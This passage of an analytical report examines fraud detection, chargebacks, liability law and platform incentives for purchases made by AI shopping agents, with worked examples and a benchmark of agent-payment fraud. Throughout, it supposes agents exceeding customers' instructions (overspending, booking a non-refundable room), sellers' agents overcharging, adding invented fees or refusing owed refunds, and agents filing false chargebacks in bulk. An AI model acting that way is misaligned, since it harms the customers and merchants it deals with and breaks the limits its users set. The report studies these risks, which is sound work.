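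The companies' own figures suggest that this works. A newer Stripe model raised the detection rate for card testing from 59% to 97%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a podcast page. The trade site The Stack cites a 64% improvement on large businesses, which appears to be the same result as a ratio (97 ÷ 59 = 1.64). Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate. Visa (2026) reports that automated attempts to guess valid card details rose 35% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Its risk centre blocked three times as many as in the previous half-year, and losses linked to such attempts fell 21.4%.

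Totals for fraud of all kinds are harder to interpret. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* says that Radar blocked $110 billion of fraud in 2025. That is nearly 6% of the $1.9 trillion in annual payments on which Stripe trains the system, but a Stripe engineer put fraud at about one payment in 1,000. Repeated attempts with the same cards may explain much of the gap. The total may also include honest payments, because Stripe can't use later disputes to check whether a blocked payment was fraudulent.

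### What agents do to the inputs

In *From bot to buyer*, Visa's product chief, Forestell (2025), writes that purchases by agents often trigger the patterns that older fraud systems block. Suppose an agent service sends 500 orders in an hour from one data centre, each with a different customer's card. A velocity check that counts cards per internet address would register the same pattern as it would for a thief using 500 stolen cards. Timing can also mislead fraud systems. If hundreds of agents are waiting for a pair of headphones to drop below $120, and the price drops at 3 a.m., they may all order within a minute, on behalf of customers who have never bought anything at that hour.

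Signals such as mouse movement disappear when no person is at the checkout, but other evidence remains. The service's customers mostly buy at ordinary prices, use cards that work, and ship to addresses they have used before. Sadanani explains in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* that Stripe relies on this kind of history across its network. Krauss (2026) writes in *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* that Stripe's payment tokens for agents also pass on risk signals, including the likelihood that a card is stolen.

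Sadanani also reports near-zero fraud since Stripe launched its agent checkout service with retailers such as Coach and Ashley Furniture. This is the company's own claim, from the service's first months. It doesn't cover agents that type card numbers into ordinary forms, or show whether agents bought what their customers wanted.

Agents also make extra checks less useful, because the customer may be asleep when the agent buys. If only 30% of customers answer the bank in time, 3D Secure in the headphone example is worth $8.10 (0.9 × 0.3 × $30), and the merchant does better by approving the order unchecked.

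In May 2026, Stripe announced a bot score for payments on its own checkout pages. The score estimates the chance that a malicious bot made the payment, for instance to buy up limited stock (Bakouch, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*). It may help separate customers' agents from hostile scripts, but a customer's own agent that overspends isn't malicious in this sense.

### Labels that record fraud but not disobedience

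A fraud model learns from what customers and merchants report, and nobody reports an agent's disobedience in a form the model can use. Suppose an agent overspends by buying $150 headphones. If the customer keeps them, the payment enters the training data as legitimate. If the customer returns them for a refund, the payment still looks legitimate, because merchants often refund honest purchases. If the customer tells the bank that the payment was unauthorised, the model learns that it was fraud and may give similar orders higher risk scores, including legitimate ones.

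The Green Sheet's *Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute* gives more examples of purchases that an agent was allowed to make but the customer didn't want, such as an automatic subscription renewal. Radar scores only the first payment of a subscription that runs through Stripe's billing service, so an unwanted renewal would get no new score, though merchants' rules would still apply to it.

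If a merchant reports an agent's mistake as fraud, the customer might be unable to buy from the shop again. When a merchant refunds a payment and marks it as fraudulent, Stripe adds the customer's email address and card to block lists.

Stripe built its own labels for card testing, and a marketplace could do the same for agent purchases by asking customers who return an item whether an agent chose it and what they had asked it to buy. The answers would be less reliable than evidence of card testing, because some customers would blame the agent for their own change of mind.

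### Why most of the flags could be wrong

If few agents disobey, even a good model could flag more orders wrongly than correctly. Suppose agents place 20,000 orders, of which 200 exceed their instructions. A model that catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 19,800 would flag 180 orders correctly and 396 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 orders that exceed instructions | 180 | 20 |
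| 19,800 orders that follow them | 396 | 19,404 |

Only 180 of the 576 flags, or 31%, are right. If the processor declined every flagged order, it would refuse more than two good orders for each bad one. If only 20 of the 20,000 orders were bad, 4% of the flags would be right.

A false decline is a legitimate order that a fraud system refuses. Stripe says that Radar blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments, which would mean no more than ten false alarms in this example. But Radar achieves that rate on labeled fraud, and any model can keep false alarms low by flagging very little. Stripe also says that Radar cuts fraud by 38% on average. If one payment in 1,000 would be fraudulent without Radar, it would stop 380 frauds in a million payments and wrongly block up to 500 legitimate ones. This rough estimate combines figures from different years, but it suggests that even a leading system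 may be wrong about as often as it is right when it blocks a payment.

False declines are hard to count because a refused customer often leaves. *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) includes figures from the payment company Spreedly for the long Black Friday weekend of 2025. Declines for suspected fraud averaged 31% more per day than on a typical November day, while payment attempts rose 20%. These figures can't show whether there were more fraud attempts that weekend or whether the systems wrongly declined more legitimate customers.

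Monica Eaton writes in The Green Sheet that older fraud systems are already rejecting legitimate orders from agents, though she doesn't say how many, and her company, Chargebacks911, sells help with disputes. She adds that agents may learn which merchants often reject their orders and stop suggesting them to buyers. Those merchants could then lose sales without ever receiving the orders.

### Honest identities and dishonest prices

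*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) is the most detailed test of fraud detection for payments made by agents. It covers agents that buy small online services without a card network. Srivastava and Paul generated artificial payment records based on a real system's catalogue of 1,647 service operations and 1,068 payments, then added twenty kinds of fraud. In six of these, the seller is who it claims to be but takes more than it should.

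The detector's thresholds were set on honest traffic, to flag no more than 10% of it. In the main test, the detector flagged 6.5% of honest traffic.

| What happens | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The agent claims an identity that doesn't match its login | 100% |
| The seller gets the agent to pay again for the same request | 100% |
| The agent exceeds its spending limit | 90% |
| The seller reveals the full price in stages | 43% |
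| The seller delivers a cheaper version than the agent paid for | 4% |
| The seller charges 15% to 70% more than it quoted | 3% |
| The seller adds an invented fee | 0% |

The detector did no better than chance on eight of the twenty kinds of fraud, including four of the six that involve a genuine seller. Overcharging is hard to catch because prices also change in honest purchases. In the honest traffic, 14.6% of purchases cost over 15% more than the quote, so flagging every such purchase would produce many false alarms. Substituting a cheaper version of a product would leave no trace in the payment records, because the price, seller and amount all match. The detector caught every case of repeated payment, but it also flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by accident, so it can detect the loss but not whether anyone cheated.

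The 90% figure for overspending probably doesn't apply to the headphone case. Each agent's limit in the benchmark was between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending, so a breach stood out from the agent's own history. Paying $150 for headphones instead of $120 wouldn't stand out in that way.

The results are also imprecise. With about 30 cases of each kind, a detection rate could be off by 19 percentage points either way, and one agent had made 81.6% of the payments in the real system. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which sells in this market, and they tested their own detector, which is free to use. They have an interest in showing that existing security tools miss this kind of fraud, and they do report that. But their main finding is their own detector's failures, so the paper is unlikely to be a sales pitch.

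### Reviewing the agent instead of the payment

The median payment in the real system was $0.007. If a human review costs $1, as Srivastava and Paul assume, checking one such payment costs 143 times what it is worth. Running the detector on the test traffic would cost $138, mostly for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, it would cost more than the payments are worth.

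The problem disappears for larger purchases. Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point at a median payment of about five cents. In the earlier example, reviewing all 576 flagged orders would cost $576, and catching 180 agents that each overspent by $30 would save customers $5,400. But the reviewer would have to ask the customers what they had wanted.

For tiny payments, Srivastava and Paul propose that staff review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it. This could also help with shopping agents, because flags that are unreliable for single orders can be informative in bulk. An agent that never disobeyed would still collect about 400 false flags in 20,000 orders, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 40. An agent with 576 flags therefore stands out, even though most of its flagged orders are fine. The platform could take the evidence to the agent's maker.

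This works only if the platform knows which agent placed each order. It also assumes that every agent has the same false alarm rate. An agent that mostly books last-minute flights might get more flags than one that buys groceries, even if it always follows instructions, so the platform should compare agents that do similar work.

### What a fraud model could do with more data

The five test cases show how little of an agent's misbehaviour appears in payment data, and what would help.

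| Test case | What a score from payment data can do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The overspender | Little, unless the amount is unusual for the cardholder | The mandate |
| The undeclared shopper | Nothing useful, and it may decline a good order | The agent's identity |
| The sham shop | Sometimes flag the shop, especially after other victims complain | The shop's record and proof of delivery |
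| The dishonest seller | Flag the seller once disputes build up, but not price-fixing | The listing and the delivered goods |
| The ownerless agent | Flag a stolen card or a link to earlier fraud | A verified owner |

The mandate would help most with overspending. Suppose half of the 20,000 orders came with a mandate and the bad orders were split evenly between the two halves. If every bad order broke a written limit, comparing orders with their mandates would catch all 100 bad orders in the half with mandates, with no false alarms. The model would flag 90 bad orders and 198 good ones in the other half, so 49% of all flags would be right instead of 31%. Processors already receive some of this data. With one type of payment token, the agent's platform sends the processor a spending allowance, according to the fraud-detection firm Ravelin.

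An agent's reasoning is less useful without the payment record. In one of Srivastava and Paul's tests, a language model that read only agents' reasoning caught 5% of cases where an agent said one thing and paid for another, because it could not see the payments.

To detect sham shops, the processor can assess the seller as well as the buyer. Bakouch describes a Radar signal that looks for misspelled brand addresses and luxury goods at implausible prices. Visa warns that criminals design counterfeit shops to deceive agents, and that these shops can pass automated security checks. Such a shop may also reuse the agent's card details. A fraud score has a fair chance of catching these later thefts, which resemble ordinary card fraud, but is unlikely to catch the agent's own payment to the shop.

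The delivered goods are the hardest evidence to use because they arrive after the payment has gone through. Stripe's custom models can use a merchant's own data, such as its product catalogue, so a merchant could in principle add its records of returns and wrong items. Those records would come too late to help the customer with the wrong headphones, but they could raise the fraud score of the next order from the same agent or seller.

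## Chargebacks, and who pays for an agent's mistake

A customer who receives the wrong headphones can still ask the bank to take the money back. The customer reports the problem, so the bank doesn't have to infer it as a fraud model does. Whoever loses money in a chargeback also has a reason to prevent the next one. With AI agents, much depends on whether the party that loses the money can correct the agent.

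### From complaint to arbitration

A dispute over a card payment usually follows these steps:

1. The customer complains to the issuer, generally within 120 days of the payment or the expected delivery.
2. The issuer chooses a reason code, the network's label for the type of complaint. Visa sorts its codes into fraud, authorisation errors, processing errors and consumer disputes, such as goods that never arrived.
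3. The issuer gives the customer a provisional refund, or lets the customer leave the disputed amount unpaid while it investigates.
4. The network takes the money from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant, along with a fee that is often $15 or more.
5. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as a delivery receipt. If the evidence convinces the issuer, the merchant gets the money back and the customer loses the provisional refund.
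6. If the banks still disagree, either can ask the network to arbitrate. The loser pays fees that can reach several hundred dollars, so few disputes over headphones get this far.

The standard chargeback codes don't cover an agent that ignored its instructions, so the dispute must be filed under the closest code. The choice of code determines what the merchant must prove. If the complaint is fraud, the merchant must show that the cardholder took part in the purchase. If the complaint is that the goods don't match their description, the merchant must show that the listing was accurate.

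Agents can weaken a merchant's evidence in a fraud dispute. Visa lets a merchant defeat a fraud claim by showing two earlier payments that the customer never disputed and that match the new one on at least two details, one of which must be the device or the IP address. An agent in the customer's own browser leaves matching details, but an order from a remote agent such as Muse probably doesn't. The merchant may then be unable to defeat a fraud claim over a purchase that the customer wanted.

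### When disputes turn into penalties

A merchant with repeated disputes can lose its ability to take cards. The limits below come from schedules that the networks published in 2025. Visa's limit for merchants fell from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026 in most regions, including the United States and Europe.

| Programme | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, for a merchant | Fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of online payments and 1,500 a month | $8 per case |
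| Visa, for an acquirer | The same measure reaches 0.7% across all its merchants | $8 per case |
| Mastercard, for a merchant | Chargebacks reach 100 a month and 1.5% of the previous month's payments | Fines from the second month, rising to $100,000 a month |
| Mastercard, higher tier | Chargebacks reach 300 a month and 3% | Fines rising to $200,000 a month |
| MATCH, the shared list of terminated merchants | The acquirer closes an account whose chargebacks exceeded 1% and $5,000 in a month | Five years on the list |

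The networks charge the acquirer, which normally passes the cost to the merchant. Because Visa's limit for an acquirer's whole business is lower than its limit for a single merchant, an acquirer may drop a merchant long before the merchant reaches its own limit of 1.5%. Acquirers check Mastercard's MATCH list before they accept a new merchant, and a merchant on the list may find no acquirer, or only an expensive one.

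These programmes work fairly well against dishonest sellers. Suppose a seller takes 10,000 Mastercard orders a month, its agent refuses refunds to the 3% of customers who are owed one, and half of those customers dispute the charge with their banks. That makes 150 chargebacks, enough to reach Mastercard's first limit. The penalty falls on the seller, who can replace the software. If a sham shop takes the money and disappears, its acquirer generally has to cover the refunds, which gives the acquirer a reason to check its clients.

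However, a small seller using the same agent can avoid Mastercard's programme, because 5,000 orders would lead to only 75 chargebacks, which is too few to qualify. Honest merchants can be penalised unfairly, because a dispute usually counts against them even if they win it.

### What it means to authorise a payment

Under American law, a customer's claim that a payment was unauthorised depends on authority, which is an agent's power to bind its principal. Actual authority is what the principal gives the agent. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own conduct gives the other side good reason to believe that the agent may act. A hotel that receives a valid card and the traveller's correct details can't know that the traveller gave the agent a $200 limit. An agent can therefore exceed its actual authority and still bind its principal.

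Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It limits a customer's loss from a lost or stolen card to $50 if the customer reports it within two business days, and to $500 in many cases where the customer reports it later. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone else makes it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit from it.

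A transfer by an overspending agent seems to fit this definition, but Regulation E makes an exception. If the customer gave someone the means of access, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank they no longer are. The official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the permission they were given. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's alert, applies the same rule to AI agents and considers the matter largely settled between customer and bank.

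Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that no court or regulator has yet tested that view. The customer would probably lose however the law classifies the agent. If the law treats the agent as a person, or as standing in for its maker, the customer gave it access. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's Assistant under a different law, the customer made the transfer.

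Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder didn't benefit. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder in Alabama had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An appeals court held the cardholder responsible because he had chosen to let the associate use the card. A customer whose agent ignores a spending limit is in much the same position, though the case doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

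Credit card customers have a second argument that debit card customers lack. Under Regulation Z, they can dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The argument is about the merchant's performance, so it doesn't matter who had authority to order.

Businesses have less protection than consumers. A bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. According to Goodwin, if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it. A firm that gives its purchasing agent the necessary codes would usually have to recover the money from the payee or the agent's maker.

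### British and European rules

In the United Kingdom and the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove that consent, and a record that someone used the card or password isn't always enough. The customer usually bears at most £35 or €50 of the loss from an unauthorised payment, but can lose this protection by being grossly negligent with a password. A dispute over an agent's payment may therefore depend more on whether the customer was careless to give the agent a password than on whether the agent had authority.

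European rules are also better at preventing overspending. For many online payments, the bank must check the customer's identity in two ways and tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. If an agent tried to pay €260, the customer would get a message on their phone showing the amount and the hotel's name. The customer could refuse, though the message might not mention that the room was non-refundable. Some small and low-risk payments are exempt from this check.

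In Britain, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also makes a credit card company jointly liable if the seller breaks the contract or misdescribes what it sells, for purchases over £100 and up to £30,000. This helps a customer who was misled by a seller's agent, but not one whose own agent chose the wrong room from an accurate listing.

### Banks move before regulators do

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published principles for shopping by AI agents. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes their warning that customers "are not sure whether they will be protected" or whom to approach if something goes wrong. The banks also warned about agents that type card numbers directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.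 They want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) points out that the banks were late, since payment companies were already building the technology.

Within two months, several large American banks had made customers responsible for losses involving outside AI tools. JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October so that a customer who gives such a tool access accepts all the losses, Colliander reports. Citi's new terms make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the tool or it leaks the customer's login details. PNC and Citizens took similar steps.

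Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that from 24 November the bank may treat an AI tool's requests as their own. According to Colliander, customers must also withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. Wells Fargo says this is because customers can withdraw access outside its systems, where it can't always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if the customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but carried on.

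These terms probably change the law less than they appear to. American consumers can't sign away their rights under the statute behind Regulation E, and both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan limit their terms to what the law allows. When a customer's agent overspends, the terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already implies. Citi's clause on hacking is more doubtful for consumer accounts, because a customer who gives a password to an agent hasn't given it to a thief who steals it from the agent, and carelessness alone doesn't raise the customer's liability under Regulation E. But customers who read the terms may not file a claim because they assume they don't have one.

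There is little official guidance on AI agents. American federal banking agencies kept agents outside their guidance throughout 2026, while state attorneys general asked Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). California has begun examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting agents' losses to customers, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December. In Britain, a survey in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* found that most of the 100 finance and risk managers questioned at online retailers were preparing for agents, but far fewer thought they had the guidance they needed. The association wants the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review to settle who is liable.

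### A refundable room under $200

Suppose an American traveller tells an agent to book a refundable hotel room for less than $200, and the agent books a non-refundable one for $260. The hotel's page stated the price and terms correctly. The traveller notices the next morning and cancels, but the hotel refuses a refund.

| How the agent paid | The traveller's best argument | Who probably loses the $260 |
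|---|---|---|
| Debit card | The agent exceeded its authority | The traveller |
| Credit card | The hotel didn't deliver what the traveller agreed to | The traveller if the hotel contests the claim, otherwise the hotel |
| American Express card, unregistered agent | The same as for other credit cards | The same as for other credit cards |
| American Express card, registered agent | American Express covers errors by registered agents | American Express |
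| PayPal balance | The payment was unauthorised | The traveller, unless PayPal accepts the claim |

If the agent paid with the traveller's debit card, Regulation E probably treats the payment as authorised, because the traveller gave the agent access to the card. The card network's rules allow disputes about poor service or misleading descriptions, but the hotel did nothing wrong.

**Credit card.** The hotel seems to have reason to believe the agent could book, so the agent probably had apparent authority. The traveller could instead argue that nobody agreed to a non-refundable room. The hotel would reply that it showed its cancellation terms before payment and the agent accepted them. The traveller never saw the terms, but chose to have software read them.

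The hotel should win if it makes that argument. But Goodwin warns that in practice merchants bear the loss from such disputes, and the cost of contesting them helps explain why. If assembling the evidence takes $40 of an employee's time and the hotel has an even chance of winning, contesting the $260 claim is worth $90 on average (0.5 × $260 − $40). With the same odds and costs, a merchant contesting a $60 claim would lose $10 on average, so it may pay for the agent's mistake without contesting it.

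In April 2026, American Express promised to protect customers from erroneous purchases by agents registered with it. Kubinec reports that the company gives payment credentials only to verified agents and checks the cardholder's identity before the cardholder can use one. Asked about the cost, Luke Gebb said that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring the company more business. The traveller would still need to show what they had instructed the agent to do. If an unregistered agent typed in the card number, the ordinary credit card rules would apply.

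PayPal treats an agent's purchase much like any other. In a guide for sellers that was online in May 2026, it said that it "does not assess AI intent or behavior" and looks at whether the customer authorised the payment and the seller delivered. By that test, a booking will probably stand if the traveller had given the agent access to the account. If PayPal did accept the traveller's claim, its Seller Protection might let the hotel keep the money, but only if the payment qualified and the hotel sent its evidence on time. A traveller who had funded the PayPal payment with a credit card could also dispute the charge with the card issuer.

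If the traveller stays at the hotel anyway, they lose only the extra $60 and the right to cancel. Their legal claim also gets weaker, because they have benefited from the booking.

### Losses that never reach the agent's maker

The agent's maker pays nothing through the dispute process in any of these cases, even though it could correct the agent for all its users. The money moves only between the traveller, the hotel and their banks. The maker may never hear of the dispute, because an ordinary chargeback need not name the software that placed the order. The card issuer often doesn't know which software was used either. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a discussion at a banking conference about how a bank could see what a shopper authorised, as well as what the agent spent.

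Suppose an agent makes a million bookings a year, and 1% of them each cost someone $60 more than the customer allowed. The losses total $600,000. A $200,000 repair that halves the errors would save $300,000, so it is worth making. But if customers, hotels and banks bear the losses, the agent's maker would spend $200,000 and save nothing directly. It might still make the repair to keep its customers, provided they notice the errors and blame the agent.

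Merchants respond to the penalties, but possibly in the wrong way. Take a shop with 100,000 Visa orders a month, 10,000 of them from agents. If customers dispute 7% of the agents' orders and 1% of the rest, the shop has 1,600 disputes, which puts it over Visa's limit and costs it $12,800 in fees. Blocking agents would bring its dispute rate back to 1% and avoid the fees, but the shop would also lose 9,300 orders that nobody disputed.

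Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, another law firm's analysis, predicts that without an accepted way to prove that a customer authorised an agent, merchants will use bot detection and fraud scores to block agents' orders. So far, agents place too few orders to force merchants to deal with the problem. If agents place one order in 6,150, a shop with 100,000 orders a month gets about 16 from agents.

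The fourth premise, that a platform can impose a cost on someone able to prevent a repeat, therefore holds for a dishonest seller's agent but mostly fails for a customer's agent. American Express's scheme is a partial exception because the company that bears the loss also decides which agents may register, so it has a reason to remove a careless agent and the power to do it.

### Bringing the maker in

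The card networks have started to impose duties on companies that let customers order through agents. Goodwin reports that Visa now requires such a company to register, verify the customer's instruction, enforce controls that match what the customer delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Visa could fine a company that breaks these rules, but that wouldn't automatically return $260 to the traveller. The traveller can claim against the company for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority, but few people will hire a lawyer to recover the price of a hotel room, and Goodwin considers the law on such claims unsettled.

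The six banks want each purchase to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). A signed mandate could supply much of this record, but the record would also have to work across different payment systems. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) lists the risk of fragmentation among competing standards as one of the main obstacles to payments by agents.

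With such a record, the networks could add a reason code for agents that exceed their instructions and count disputes against each agent as well as each merchant. In the shop example, Visa would see that one agent caused 700 disputes at a shop whose other customers seldom complained. The shop would no longer need to block every agent to protect its own dispute record.

Counting disputes would work better if the agent's maker also paid for them. An issuer could refund the traveller and recover the money from the registered maker, who would have to accept liability in order to register. Large merchants can already shift this risk to agent companies by contract, Goodwin says, but smaller merchants usually lack the bargaining power. A network rule would give a small hotel the same protection as a large chain.

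European law requires a company that starts payments from customers' bank accounts to have a licence and insurance or a similar guarantee. If the company causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from the company. The rule was written for bank transfers, so it wouldn't cover every agent that types a card number into a form, and it doesn't make the company pay for every bad choice an agent makes. But it shows that lawmakers can give customers a quick refund without leaving the bank with the loss.

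Charging the maker also has drawbacks. A large company can absorb thousands of $60 refunds, but a student with twenty users may not be able to post a deposit or buy insurance. Nobody can collect from the maker of an open model that a customer runs at home. Customers may also write vaguer instructions if someone else pays for the result. Under a sensible rule, makers would therefore pay only when an agent breaches limits that the customer stated clearly, such as the price and refund terms in the hotel case.

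### When customers blame the agent falsely

Merchants already face customers who receive what they ordered and then tell the bank they didn't. Agents give these customers a new excuse. Goodwin expects some people who dislike an agent's choice to present it as the merchant's failure. A traveller could have an agent book cheap non-refundable rooms and, whenever plans changed, claim to have asked for refundable ones. If the issuer believed the claim each time, the traveller would get free cancellation at the hotels' expense.

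Even a low rate of dishonesty could make it hard to trust customers' complaints that an agent exceeded its instructions. Suppose agents make 10,000 bookings and exceed their instructions in 100 of them. If all 100 of those customers complain, and 1% of the other 9,900 complain falsely, the issuer receives 199 complaints, of which 99 are false. Without a record of the instructions, the issuer has little basis for telling which complaints are true.

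A record of the customer's instructions, made before the purchase, would show when a traveller falsely claims to have asked for a refundable room. Neither the customer nor the agent's maker can be allowed to alter it. The customer could delete part of the conversation with the agent, and a maker that must pay for errors has a reason to delete logs that show them. A copy held by the bank or card network would be more reliable, though it would reveal more about the customer's shopping.

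Some disputes would remain even with a perfect record. In one of Goodwin's examples, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the passenger gave, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could say that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the maker could reply that the passenger never mentioned connection times. A person would have to decide what the agent should have understood, and for a cheap ticket that decision could cost more than the fare.

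Agents can also file chargebacks. PayPal's guide warns that automated systems may submit them in bulk, including false claims that goods never arrived, and that even a small error rate could produce many false claims. If a service monitored a million deliveries and wrongly reported 0.5% as missing, merchants would face 5,000 false claims. Merchants could defeat many of these with tracking records, but they would still have to find and submit the record for each claim before the deadline.

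The same automation would help honest customers. Someone who loses $30 to an overspending agent may not think the money is worth an evening of forms, but might file a complaint if it took only a one-sentence request to an agent. However, the agent filing the complaint might be the one that overspent, or another product of the same company.

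## Where a platform's interests conflict with good enforcement

Visa could count disputes against each AI agent, and Amazon could ban a dishonest customer-service agent from its site. Either company would pay for the work and lose some sales, while most of the benefit would go to others. The fifth premise, that a platform will enforce whenever it should and only then, therefore depends on how enforcement affects the platform's income.

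A platform has an incentive conflict when the enforcement most profitable for it is not what serves everyone best. The platform may then tolerate a harmful agent or bar a harmless one.

### A test for the conflict

Take a single measure against a single agent, such as a ban. The platform profits from it when

sL + R > c + F

L is the harm the measure would prevent, and s is the share of that harm the platform bears through refunds, fines or lost customers. R is the revenue the measure protects from a rival, such as income from ads that people stop seeing once another company's software shops for them. c is the cost of acting, and F is the fees the platform would lose.

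Society as a whole gains when

L > c + W

W is the value of the trade the measure would stop, including what buyers and sellers lose as well as the platform's fees. The share s is left out because everyone's losses count. R is left out because protecting it mostly gives one company money that would otherwise go to another company or stay with customers.

Two examples, in thousands of dollars a month, show how the answers can differ.

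| | L | s | R | c | F | W | Platform | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful agent | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 10 < 17, so it tolerates the agent | 100 > 32, so a ban is worthwhile |
| Harmless agent | 0 | 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 8 > 5, so it bars the agent | 0 < 12, so a ban does damage |

The platform in the top row would tolerate up to $170,000 of harm a month (17 ÷ 0.1), although a ban is worthwhile once the harm passes $32,000. The two biases can also cancel out. If the harmful agent also threatened $8,000 of the platform's advertising income, the platform would ban it (18 > 17). Customers would then be safer, even though the platform acted to protect its advertising.

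The answer also depends on which measure the platform uses. Asking customers to confirm each order might prevent most of the harm and lose only $3,000 of legitimate trade, so it could be worthwhile for an agent that is too useful to ban.

Outsiders rarely know these numbers. Lawsuits and leaked documents have revealed a few, though for ticket brokers and advertisers rather than AI agents.

### Ticketmaster and the ticket brokers

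In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster lets brokers buy far more concert tickets than its limits allow because it earns fees when the brokers resell them.

The brokers work much as a dishonest principal with many shopping agents might. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025), they use software that logs in to many accounts at once and makes each login appear to come from a different place. One broker used 1,075 accounts to buy 8,518 tickets to a single Travis Scott concert, where the limit was eight. The accounts averaged 7.9 tickets each, so they looked acceptable individually.

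The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster could see the connection between the accounts. Ticketmaster gives large brokers a program, TradeDesk, that gathers the tickets from all their accounts for resale, and it pays each broker on a single invoice. One internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. If the allegations are true, Ticketmaster satisfied the second and third premises, because it knew who the buyers were and that they were breaking the rules, but it did not satisfy the fifth.

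Ticketmaster can collect fees on a ticket's original sale and, if the ticket is resold, from both the broker (5–8% of the resale price) and the final buyer (17–23%). In early 2020 it estimated that limiting brokers to 4, 8 or 16 tickets per concert would make it lose more than five million resale tickets a year, nearly $220 million in revenue and over $26 million in operating income, and it did not impose the limits.

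These figures allow a rough version of the test. The lost income comes to about $5 per ticket. In one of the FTC's examples, a broker paid about $81,000 for 772 Coldplay tickets that later resold for over $170,000, a markup of about $115 each. In another, for Chris Stapleton, the markup was about $69. Ticketmaster would therefore have had to bear only about 5% to 8% of the fans' extra cost before the limits paid for themselves. It probably bore less, since it handles about 80% of ticketing at major concert venues and a disappointed fan can seldom buy elsewhere. (The FTC chose these examples, so typical markups may be lower.)

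In 2021 Ticketmaster tried a tool that used outside identity checks to stop purchases from fake accounts. Brokers complained, and an employee wrote that the company had turned the tool down "since it was too effective". A senior executive wrote in another internal email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy".

These allegations are unproven. The FTC says it files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and that the court will decide the case. Ticketmaster asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 applies to resellers and not to ticketing platforms, as Godoy (2026) reported in January. The judge refused (Houghton, 2026), and the two sides must now exchange evidence.

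In its formal answer, filed in October with sixteen defences, Live Nation argues that independent scalpers caused any harm and that the FTC is turning the law against the companies it was meant to help. The company says it has spent more than $1 billion fighting scalping since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025, according to *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026). These figures are consistent with either side's account, because a company could block millions of outsiders' bots and still make an exception for the large brokers whose resales it earns from.

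### Meta and the price of banning a scammer

A sham shop may pay for advertisements to attract customers, and the company that sells them then profits from the fraud. In 2025 the Reuters journalists Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham examined internal documents on this problem from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and now makes the shopping agent Muse. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints their articles.

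In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. That threshold makes sense for a company that considers banning an honest advertiser 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one (0.95 ÷ 0.05).

The headphone merchant from the fraud-scoring example earns $30 on an honest sale and loses $105 on a fraudulent one. If it can only approve or refuse, it should refuse an order once the chance of fraud exceeds 22% (30 ÷ 135). A ban does more damage than one refused order, so Meta has reason to require a higher chance of fraud before it bans an account. But Meta collects revenue from the frauds it lets through, whereas the merchant loses money on those it misses.

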